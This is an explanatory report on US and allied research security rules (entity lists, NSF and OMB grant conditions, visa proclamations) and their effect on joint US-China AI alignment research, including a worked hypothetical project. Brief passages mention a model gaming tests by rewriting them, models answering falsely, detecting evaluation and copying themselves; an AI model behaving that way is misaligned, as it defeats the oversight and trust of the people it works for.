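# Research security rules and joint AI alignment research between Western and Chinese scientists

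## What research security rules are, and how Western and Chinese safety researchers work together

Research security rules are meant to stop foreign states from improperly benefiting from or influencing research done in other countries. In the United States and several allied countries, these rules are now aimed mainly at China, and they apply to university departments where American, European and Chinese scientists study the same AI systems. Some of this research is about the safety of those systems. Scientists, security officials and policy researchers disagree about whether the rules should treat safety research differently from other work.

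Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The model may learn to rewrite the tests and leave the fault where it was; an alignment researcher looks for a way of training that produces the repair. Interpretability is work on reading what happens inside an AI model from its internal computations. A researcher might record those computations while a model answers thousands of questions, some truthfully and some not, and look for a pattern that turns up only with the false answers. Both belong to the wider field of AI safety, which also takes in criminal misuse, cyberattacks and a good deal else. (Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so translations of Chinese work often say "security" where a Western laboratory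 would say "safety".)

### The four instruments

The American framework rests mainly on a presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Together they set expectations on disclosure, training and university security programmes, according to Boise State University's *Regulatory Background*. Tam Dao, a former FBI agent who now oversees research security at Rice University, said in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025) that the tightening began nearly a decade before 2025, when intelligence agencies started passing information about foreign influence to the agencies that fund science. In March 2024, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned that China was steering basic research toward military needs while restricting the flow of information out of the country, which could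 leave American partners with little in return. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes its task as balancing research security with international collaboration.

Governments have four main instruments. One is entry rules, which decide who may enter a country or a laboratory. Most work through visas, but some keep people out of a particular site. Under a US defence law, scientists from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia cannot work at the three laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration unless they have US resident status. In February 2025, around 60 non-citizens, mostly Chinese, lost access to the Lawrence Livermore campus.

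Disclosure rules require researchers to report their foreign ties. At many universities, researchers fill out an annual form listing collaborators and their affiliations, travel, gifts, funding sources and possible conflicts of interest. They provide similar information again when they apply for a federal grant.

Governments use restricted-party lists to ban, or require permission for, some dealings with particular organisations or people. The best known is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. A listed institution is a university, laboratory or company on at least one such list.

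Some conditions on public research grants apply generally. People named on federal research applications must complete security training each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*. Guidelines issued in 2024 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) require larger universities to certify that they run a research security programme. Other conditions apply only to a particular applicant, after an official has reviewed that person's contacts.

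These measures often work in sequence. A researcher discloses a co-author in Shanghai, for example, and an official checks the co-author's university against the lists. If it matches, the agency requests what the agencies call mitigation, which can mean taking more training, refusing foreign travel money, meeting with counterintelligence staff, or ending the collaboration. The researcher then agrees or gives up the grant. Dao told Physics Today that flags are common and that the agencies want to "get to 'yes'". Some of the scientists in the same article had decided not to find out whether they would be approved, and one had stopped answering email from China altogether.

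### Export control, and three kinds of permission

Grant conditions apply to funded research, while export controls apply regardless of who paid for the work. Export controls require permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge goes to foreign parties. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, explaining a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese student in a Boston laboratory can count as one. The fundamental research exclusion leaves research intended for open publication outside US export controls. It does not cover the shipment of a controlled instrument to a foreign partner, and it has no effect on visas or grant conditions.

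An exemption, such as the fundamental research exclusion, removes a whole category of activity from a prohibition, so nobody has to apply. A licence is the permission that an export-control rule requires. The sender applies, and the transfer becomes lawful once the authority approves it. A waiver is an official's permission for one case while the prohibition stays in force.

The ban at the nuclear laboratories allows for waivers, but Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, said that "the way the government works, that never happens." The ban was only months old, so he was judging from experience rather than from a record of refusals. His remark suggests why the legal form matters to scientists, who can plan a three-year study around an exemption but have to wait for someone's approval if they need a licence or a waiver.

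### The Chinese groups

Chinese research on AI safety has grown fast from a small base. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that tracks the field, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety (the safety of the most capable general-purpose models). Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report listed 57 papers for April of that year and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Only some of the papers in these counts are about alignment or interpretability.

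Universities play a larger role in AI safety research in China than in the West. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution reports finding no counterpart to the American safety nonprofits during two weeks in the country in July 2026. The law is part of the reason. EconoTimes notes that foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner before they can pay for anything there. This matters for research security because restricted-party lists name institutions, and Chinese safety researchers mostly work inside large ones.

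Several centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing are involved in AI safety. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is dean of both its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In July 2026 the college launched an AI safety hub modelled on shared research centres in Berkeley and London. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance works on policy.

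The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and Peking University helps to build it. Beijing Normal University lists itself as the other partner in *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment means aligning systems more capable than the people who check them.

IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as a government-backed research institution. The laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's count. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that capability and safety should rise together, along what he calls a 45-degree line. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 the laboratory published a risk-reduction strategy, made with Concordia, and results from its own tests of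 frontier models. Zhou also chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs include someone from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for work toward mutual international recognition of test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This record gives Western researchers some reason to work with the laboratory and some reason to be wary of it.

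The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also government-backed, released the FlagSafe platform in May 2026 with Peking University and other institutions. It brings together research on attacking models, defending them and examining their internal workings, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

Concordia AI mostly measures AI risk, publishes reports and convenes meetings. Its public risk monitor plots 47 frontier models by capability and safety. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

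*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the newer China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and agencies with direct government ties. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, created an Alignment & Preparedness team in October 2026 and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

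### Forms of joint work

Co-authorship is the easiest form of collaboration for an official to spot, because a paper prints each author's institution under the title. In 2025, Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford programme wrote together on AI safety as a global public good. Yaqi Li lists this work among other joint products in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute.

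Researchers in visiting posts work in another group's laboratory and learn working methods that papers don't describe. Tsinghua's new hub plans to send students out and host foreign residents, and its founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

Researchers may be able to share data and models without any contact. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers that close interpretability work requires. An American can therefore study the inside of a Chinese model without contacting anyone in China. Published papers are just as easy to share, and slides at the Tsinghua launch credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Unpublished work circulates less freely. At an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference, the Cognitive Revolution host saw a talk on switching off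 the hazardous parts of a model. He thought it was essentially the same idea that the American firm AE Studio had developed with Anthropic, and that the two projects were independent. His impression is based on a slide, since the Chinese project has no paper online.

A conference hosted by Singapore's government in April 2025 led to a statement of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in July 2026. Beijing Normal University reported that a standing research network was launched at a 2025 meeting of an alliance of science organisations, with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as chairs.

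Diplomats use the term Track II for meetings between scientists or other experts who have no government mandate. The best-known example in AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, started in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024). The fifth session, in London in April 2026, ended with a warning that groups with modest technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to a second Tsinghua University notice (2026).

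Smaller visits also take place. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco on China's approach to safety. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that the Americans the delegation met wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Separately, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold an official "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

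Li argues that this kind of research cooperation intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. His evidence is mostly dialogues, joint statements and a shared glossary, and private foundations funded much of this activity. Meetings held without federal grants don't have to meet grant conditions. Publicly funded laboratory work is more exposed to such conditions, and his examples provide little evidence of how it has fared.

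### An invented project

In a hypothetical project, a professor at an American university who holds a federal grant works with her doctoral student, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, and a colleague at a listed university in China. They study the internals of an open-weight model to find the pattern of computation that appears when the model detects that it is being tested. The student runs the experiments in the professor's laboratory. The colleague designs the test questions and receives code and recorded computations by file transfer. All three plan to publish the results under their own names.

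The professor has to disclose her collaboration with the colleague, and her funder may attach conditions. The student needs his visa, and showing him anything under export control may count as a deemed export. Before sending the colleague a file, the professor has to check whether his university's listing forbids it, although the fundamental research exclusion is relevant because they plan to publish. China also has rules on what the colleague may send abroad.

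People who want to restrict such work say the professor should drop the colleague, because a listed institution may use even a safety result to benefit the Chinese state. Defenders of open basic research reply that the work should be allowed, whatever its topic, because the team intends to publish everything. Others would exempt safety findings specifically, which they consider a public good, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using them. Advocates of sharing by area would let the team exchange some kinds of safety work but not others, depending on how much each could improve a model's capabilities or reveal secrets.

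## Entity lists and grant conditions: which Chinese partners a researcher may work with

Whether the professor in the hypothetical project may keep working with her Chinese colleague depends on where he works and who funds her research. US export law lets her write papers with people at institutions on the export lists, but funding agencies are moving toward forbidding this in research they fund. They are using those lists, among others, to decide which partners to prohibit.

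### What an Entity List entry forbids

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation when it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The organisation need not have broken any law.

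After that, anyone who wants to send the organisation items "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) needs a licence. These items include most commercial goods, software and technology of American origin, wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American technology. Each entry sets its own scope, but entries for Chinese research institutions commonly cover every such item, with a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence. A laptop that an American university could post to an unlisted Chinese department without a licence will need one if the department belongs to a listed institution.

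An entity list entry restricts what can be sent to the listed party, but not most of what comes from it. A researcher in Boston can read a listed institution's papers, run software it has released, talk to its staff at a conference, or write a paper with them. Published information is not subject to the EAR, and under the fundamental research exclusion she can also email draft code to a co-author at a listed university if they both intend to release it.

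She loses this freedom if she lets a sponsor veto publication, because the work then no longer counts as fundamental research. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a chip company gives her a confidential design to study, the design stays subject to export controls even if she publishes every result in an open journal, and she may not pass it to the co-author without a licence.

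In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026) argues against the newer grant conditions. 胡 says that neither the Entity List nor the Pentagon's list of military companies ever barred research ties, and that NSF is stretching both. The article is partisan but right about published research. It doesn't mention that an Entity List entry does restrict the equipment and confidential material that many joint projects also need.

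### The Pentagon's two lists

The Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War) keeps two relevant lists, each named after a section of a defence act. The 1260H list names what the department considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Its direct effect is that, since the end of June 2026, the department may not sign procurement contracts with them. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025, and 胡 also mentions Baidu and BYD. All three are large commercial firms, and Tencent and Baidu also publish AI research.

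The 1286 list is aimed at universities and institutes. Congress asked for it in 2018, and the Defense Department first published it in 2023. It covers institutions that the department links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, a state policy of moving technology between civilian and military users, along with some institutions in other countries. A 1286 listing does not create a licence requirement. The list was written to guide decisions about research funding, so its purpose is closer than the Entity List's to how agencies now use all these lists.

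The University of California, San Francisco, reminds its researchers that the lists come from different laws and differ in their purposes and legal restrictions. The Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies bars almost all dealings with them. The Commerce Department's Unverified List names parties whose use of American goods the department has been unable to check, which is a much weaker finding. A grant condition that refers to "restricted parties" applies equally to parties on all the lists.

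### Which of the Chinese safety groups are listed

BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List in March 2025, in a batch of 80 organisations, and tied the listing to China's military modernisation. A year earlier the academy had helped to convene the Beijing dialogue on red lines for AI. American researchers need a licence to send the academy a graphics card, but they can still study whatever it publishes on FlagSafe, its safety platform.

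The US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu had signed the international safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Zhipu's open-weight models remain free to download.

Tsinghua University is the most important safety group known to be off the lists. 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language retelling of a report in *Science*, cites it as an example of a well-known institution not on NSF's lists in July 2026. This information is second-hand and several months old, and the lists change often.

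BIS adds institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the Entity List one at a time, so a university has to look up each institute it wants to work with under that institute's own name. The Institute of Computing Technology has been on the list since December 2022, but its entry does not cover the Institute of Automation, which leads the Beijing laboratory for superalignment.

*General Research Security Requirements*, from RPI, a technical university in New York State, names Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China as examples of listed universities. It does not mention Peking University, Beijing Normal University or Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it warns that its examples are incomplete and that researchers should not assume an institution is permitted because it is not among them.

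Chinese AI researchers often hold both a university chair and a post at a laboratory. The grant conditions discussed below extend to employees of listed institutions, so they cover a professor at an unlisted university who also works for the Beijing Academy, which is listed. Someone who checked only the affiliation on her latest paper could miss her second post.

### How trade lists became grant conditions

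Agencies began by treating a listing as a warning sign. From 2023, Defense Department reviewers weighed applicants' ties to listed organisations when assessing basic research proposals, and could accept mitigation measures. NSF introduced a similar framework in 2024, under which it asked whether senior researchers held posts with listed parties or received money from them. At Berkeley Lab, which the Energy Department funds, the *International Affiliations/Foreign Engagements Guidance* generally allows staff to collaborate and publish with researchers at Chinese universities on fundamental research. The laboratory must pay all of its own costs, the topic must be reviewed against a technology matrix, and the partner institution must not be restricted.

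Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, proposed a stricter rule in his SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025. The act would have cut off federal research money to scientists who worked with people affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including by co-authoring papers with them or advising them as graduate students. It also applied to the previous five years, so a scientist could have lost funding over a paper that was lawful and unremarkable when it was published. Hundreds of Stanford faculty members signed a protest organised by the physicist Peter Michelson. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final defence bill in December 2025.

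The executive branch then moved in the same direction. According to the Science report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, the Defense Department acted against such collaborations early in 2026, and NSF's later ban aligned it with the department. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* also describes NSF's change as consistent with the department's approach. A scientist with Defense Department money therefore cannot assume that mitigation will still allow a project with a listed partner to go ahead.

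Three broader measures followed between May and July 2026. Senator Jim Banks introduced S. 4525, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and five days later Moolenaar introduced its House companion, H.R. 8901 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a new section of the federal grant rules, 2 CFR 200.220, in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). NSF announced its ban on 8 July in letter NSF 26-022, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*.

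| | H.R. 8901 and S. 4525 | NSF 26-022 | Proposed 2 CFR 200.220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Everyone who receives, takes part in or works under a federal research award | Organisations that NSF funds, and their senior or key personnel | Recipients and subrecipients of federal grants |
| Which partners are off limits | Entities on fourteen named lists or any similar list, and people "associated" with them | Entities on twelve lists, and their employees | Covered countries, bodies they own or control, bodies tied to their military or intelligence services, and some listed entities |
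| What counts as collaboration | Defined, and includes co-authorship and data sharing | Undefined | Undefined |
| Waivers | Agency head, case by case, with notice to Congress within 30 days | None in Steptoe's account | Agency head or designee, on finding no security risk and a national interest |
| Status in early December 2026 | Sent to committee in May | Planned for fiscal year 2027, with research groups still asking for changes | Blocked by Congress until 11 December |

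The table also shows why accounts of the new rules give different numbers of lists. RPI and Ohio State University both count twelve in the appendix to NSF's letter. The two bills name fourteen and also cover any other list that the president or certain departments designate. Both bills include the Unverified List, so a university could lose its American co-authors because BIS could not complete a check.

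NSF's change is large because it replaces case-by-case approval with a full ban on restricted entities and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The letter does not single out a country, but hundreds of Chinese institutions are on the lists. NSF also has considerable leverage over universities. For example, it is the second-largest federal funder of the University of Kentucky, whose *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* puts the university's NSF funding at $37.3 million for fiscal year 2026.

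### What counts as working together

The definition in H.R. 8901 covers any activity carried out as part of a federally funded award. Its examples include joint projects, co-authorship, exchange of data or results, joint laboratories, visiting posts and shared supervision of students, and an agency head can add others. A paper with one listed co-author would meet the definition if a federal award paid for the American side.

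The bill's examples of data sharing include "access to datasets, software, or research infrastructure," which could matter a good deal for interpretability research. An American team that downloads Zhipu's published model weights has obtained software from a listed company. The surrounding text suggests a two-way exchange, and a download from a public website is hard to call a collaboration with anyone. But the bill leaves implementation to the White House science office, which would have to decide whether such downloads count. A team that studies only downloaded Chinese models would want to know before applying for a grant.

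NSF's letter doesn't define research collaboration, according to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). Steptoe advises clients to review joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing, since any of them might count. RPI tells its researchers to assume that co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work with someone at a listed institution is collaboration. 华侨网 reports that research advocates had asked about harder cases, such as an open scientific conversation at a conference. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities, said co-authorship doesn't always count as collaboration, although the National Institutes of Health treats it as one factor in deciding.

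Universities have a strong reason to read the undefined term broadly. Under NSF's plan, senior researchers and a university official must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. A false certification can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its loss. Steptoe notes that recklessness is enough for liability, so a university can't protect itself by declining to check. The firm recommends that a central office vet applications that professors used to prepare on their own.

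Some of NSF's restrictions also extend beyond the research it funds. A senior researcher on an NSF award may not hold a post at a listed institution or take research support from one, whatever the topic. The ban on collaborating, however, applies only to NSF-funded research. She could therefore work with a listed partner on a separate project paid for by a foundation, as long as the partner's institution gave her no support. Foundations already fund much of the safety dialogue with China, so this is a practical route, at least for researchers who can keep the two projects separate.

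OMB's proposal would also expressly allow collaborations that use non-federal funds, but keeping the money separate would be harder. The ban covers research, travel, technical assistance and "indirect costs allocable to such collaborations", meaning a share of general expenses such as buildings and administration. A professor who meets a foundation-funded partner in a federally supported laboratory would need accounts that show who paid for the room.

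### Which countries the budget office's rule would cover

The proposed section 200.220 covers any country that a statute, executive order or other federal law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to security-related sanctions or restrictions. It doesn't name the countries. 华侨网 mentions China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries also includes Cuba and the Maduro government of Venezuela. "Country of particular concern" is a term from American religious-freedom law, and the State Department has applied it to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others. Read literally, the rule would cover far more countries than most accounts suggest, though OMB may not have intended this.

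China falls under OMB's rule on any reading, and the words "owned or controlled by" matter more for Chinese partners. China's leading universities are public, so the rule would cover them whether or not they appear on a list. The retelling of Science's report gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recruited from Berkeley. American grantees could work with him under NSF's lists but not under OMB's rule. The same would be true of Andrew Yao and the other safety researchers at Tsinghua. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, might fall outside the rule unless an official decided that it acted on the government's behalf.

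OMB presents the rule as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, a restriction on dealings with China that Congress has attached to NASA's budget since 2011. To grant an exception to the rule, the agency head or a designee must find that the activity serves the national interest and "does not pose a risk to national security". This wording excludes projects with even a small risk, including those whose benefits would justify it. H.R. 8901 would let an official approve a project because it was essential to a defined scientific purpose, even if some risk remained. None of the three measures has a separate provision for safety research.

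A second part of the OMB proposal applies to partners in every foreign country, including allies. Under a "domestic-first framework", an agency could include foreign work in a research award only if it found the work justified and in the national interest. Agencies would consider whether the partner offers expertise or data that the United States can't reasonably supply. A Chinese group that had built a large set of safety tests in Chinese might qualify. A group that ran standard interpretability methods on a public model would be less likely to. Section 200.220 would still apply to either group.

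### Where the measures stood in December 2026

OMB had hoped to put its rule into effect on 1 October 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). The rule would rewrite much of federal grantmaking, not just the parts on foreign ties, and had drawn nearly 49,000 comments by 8 July. A stopgap budget law signed on 2 September bars OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Those votes were for keeping the government open, so they don't show how many members object to the section on foreign collaboration.

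In early December, the freeze on OMB's proposed grants rule was about to expire. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, the American Institute of Biological Sciences asked its supporters to lobby for an extension. It also wanted Congress to make clear that the freeze binds individual agencies, because some were writing parts of the proposal into their own policies.

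NSF's ban has a separate legal basis. The agency tied it to new guidance for grant recipients. USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026) told researchers in July that the ban was not yet in effect. University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026) gave 1 October as the expected effective date. University of South Alabama's *Research Security* says NSF had begun to incorporate the restrictions before full implementation.

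AIBS reports that NSF, after reading the comments on its draft guidance, removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. The ban on listed partners came from NSF's own letter, so this change may not have affected it. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 4 December that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals but still faced calls to revise its research security policies, which suggests that some form of the ban survived. A researcher preparing a proposal that week would have been wise to plan for it.

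### Access to the models themselves

When someone uses a closed model through a website or a programming interface, its learned numbers, or weights, stay on the company's servers. This access is enough to test how the model behaves, but usually not to do interpretability research.

Model weights that a developer has released for anyone to download are outside the EAR, so an American can discuss them with a colleague at a listed university. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR like other private software. Sending them to a laboratory on the Entity List would normally require a licence, even if both sides wanted only to check the model for signs of deception.

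In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models to much of the world. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Because policy can reverse within months, a team that depends on closed weights takes a legal risk that a team using open weights avoids.

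AI companies also restrict access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese safety group therefore can't count on even ordinary access to the leading American models. In practice, joint interpretability work is mostly limited to open-weight models, and its findings may not carry over to the closed models that American companies consider most capable.

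### Canada and the European Union

Canada publishes a list of research organisations whose researchers can be ineligible for federal grants. When the policy took effect in May 2024, the list had about a hundred institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian. A federal funder will refuse a grant if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, and a researcher with a named role is affiliated with a listed institution or receives support from it. The policy doesn't cover research that only uses existing technology, so an interpretability team might argue that it is examining AI systems and not advancing them. Co-authoring a paper with someone at a listed institution doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, because the rule concerns the applicants' own affiliations.

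The European Union relies more on eligibility limits. Under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, Chinese organisations generally do not qualify for EU money. Since 2023 they have also been excluded from "innovation actions", which bring technology closer to market. The European Commission can close individual calls to outsiders to protect strategic interests, and has done so for some digital and space topics. These limits cover participation in EU-funded projects, so they don't forbid a European professor from writing a paper with a Chinese colleague outside such a project.

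### The invented project under each rule

Suppose the professor's grant comes from NSF and her colleague works at Beihang. Under export law alone, the project can go ahead almost as planned. The model is public and the team intends to publish everything, so she may send him code and recorded computations, but not a server. If an American company offered her a closed model to study, she could not share its weights with him.

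Once NSF's ban takes effect, she can't include him in the funded work. Steptoe could not tell whether the ban would apply to grants already running, so an existing award might give her some time. Beihang couldn't lend her computing power either, because that would be research support from a listed institution. The doctoral student could stay, because the ban depends on a person's employer, not nationality. But the University of Rochester warns that the ban also covers former students who take jobs at listed institutions. If he finished his degree and joined Beihang before the paper was done, she could no longer use the grant to work on it with him.

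H.R. 8901 would apply to the student as well as the professor, and it would clearly prohibit the joint paper. She could request a waiver, arguing that the collaboration was essential to a defined scientific purpose. The agency would ask whether somebody else could write the test questions, and somebody else could write most of them.

If she replaced the Beihang colleague with one at Tsinghua, NSF's ban and H.R. 8901 would both allow the project, as long as Tsinghua stayed off the lists and the new colleague had no second post at a listed laboratory. OMB's rule would still stop it, because Tsinghua is a state university.

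Her remaining option under all three measures is to fund the joint work privately. The foundation would have to pay for the hours she and the student spend on it, and for the joint work's share of the laboratory's costs. She would also have to keep the results separate from her NSF project, which is difficult when both projects concern the same model and the same student runs the experiments.

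## Visas and disclosure duties: the rules that fall on individual researchers

Private funding can free the professor's joint work from grant conditions, but her student's visa is still subject to entry rules that apply whoever funds the research. For Chinese scientists, these rules depend largely on where they have studied or worked. Disclosure rules apply mainly to the professor, because her name is on the grant application.

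### Proclamation 10043

The main American entry rule for Chinese researchers, *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), suspends the entry of certain Chinese citizens who want to study or do research in the United States on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many visiting scholars). It applies to people with ties to any Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy on which the Pentagon's 1286 list is also based. Ties include studying or working at such an entity, doing research on its behalf, and receiving funding from it.

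Past study, employment and research count as much as current ties, and the proclamation sets no time limit. A consular officer can refuse a 35-year-old computer scientist over a bachelor's degree she finished at 22, even if she has worked in Canada ever since. The proclamation's exemption for undergraduates covers only those coming to America for undergraduate study.

The proclamation doesn't name any universities. It lets the State Department decide, in its "sole discretion", who is covered, so applicants largely have to guess whether they are from other people's refusals. Universities that answer to China's industry ministry and do a lot of defence work, such as Beihang, are obvious candidates.

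Ties to companies may now also lead to visa denials, according to Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*. The Pentagon's June 2026 1260H list names 188 companies, including Alibaba, and describes several of the best known as contributors to military-civil fusion. The firm infers that someone who has worked for one of them could be denied a visa, though this is a lawyer's reading and not State Department policy. If this reading is right, it would affect people who have worked on Alibaba's open-weight models, who would be natural recruits for an American laboratory studying them.

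The proclamation exempts green-card holders, the spouses of American citizens, and people working in a field that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. Officials can also grant a waiver in the national interest. The exemption by field would be the most useful to an alignment researcher, but the State Department's summary of military-civil fusion lists AI among the technologies China is seeking. For the exemption to apply, officials would have to treat alignment as a separate field.

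The proclamation doesn't cover other types of visa. It doesn't stop a Beihang professor from attending a three-day workshop on a business visitor's visa, or an American company from hiring a Beihang graduate on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. In September 2025, however, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The US Chamber of Commerce sued the following month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Homeland Security*.

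### How many people the rules keep out

Official figures give only a rough ceiling for refusals under the proclamation, because the State Department's annual statistics combine all presidential entry bans on one line. For temporary visas, *Table XIX* shows 1,209 findings of ineligibility on that line in fiscal year 2023, and *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* shows 1,102 in 2024. Some of the applicants were not Chinese scientists, because other proclamations were also in force. Applicants overcame only 48 such findings in 2024, with a waiver or by showing that a ban didn't apply to them.

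In the same year, consular officers made 136 findings under an older legal ground that covers espionage, sabotage and illegal technology transfer. To use that ground, an officer needs a reason to suspect the particular applicant, whereas a ban based on affiliation can exclude people whom nobody suspects of anything.

The tables leave out people who never applied and people who lost visas they already had. Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020) covers roughly the first three months of the proclamation, when the State Department also used it to revoke existing visas.

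Chinese enrolment at American universities has fallen every year since 2019–20. 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026) cites the Institute of International Education's annual count of about 254,000 Chinese students in 2025–26, 4% fewer than the year before and about a third below the peak of 373,000. Entry rules are not the only cause, since the pandemic, higher costs and recruitment by other countries also contributed. Foreign graduate students do much of the work in research laboratories, and a preliminary survey of more than 800 American institutions in autumn 2026 found 15% fewer of them than a year earlier.

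### The 2025 announcement

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students". His statement, reported in WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*, mentioned students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and students in "critical fields", but defined neither group. The party has about 100 million members, and almost any list of critical fields would include AI. Read broadly, the statement covered the student in the hypothetical project.

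Revocation on that scale doesn't seem to have happened. Chinese enrolment fell by 4% the following academic year, while total foreign enrolment fell by 3%. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) cites reports that more than 8,000 foreign students had lost their visas or their student status by December 2025. This total covers all nationalities and doesn't separate cases involving research ties from those with other causes, such as political speech. Since June 2025, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to make their social media profiles public.

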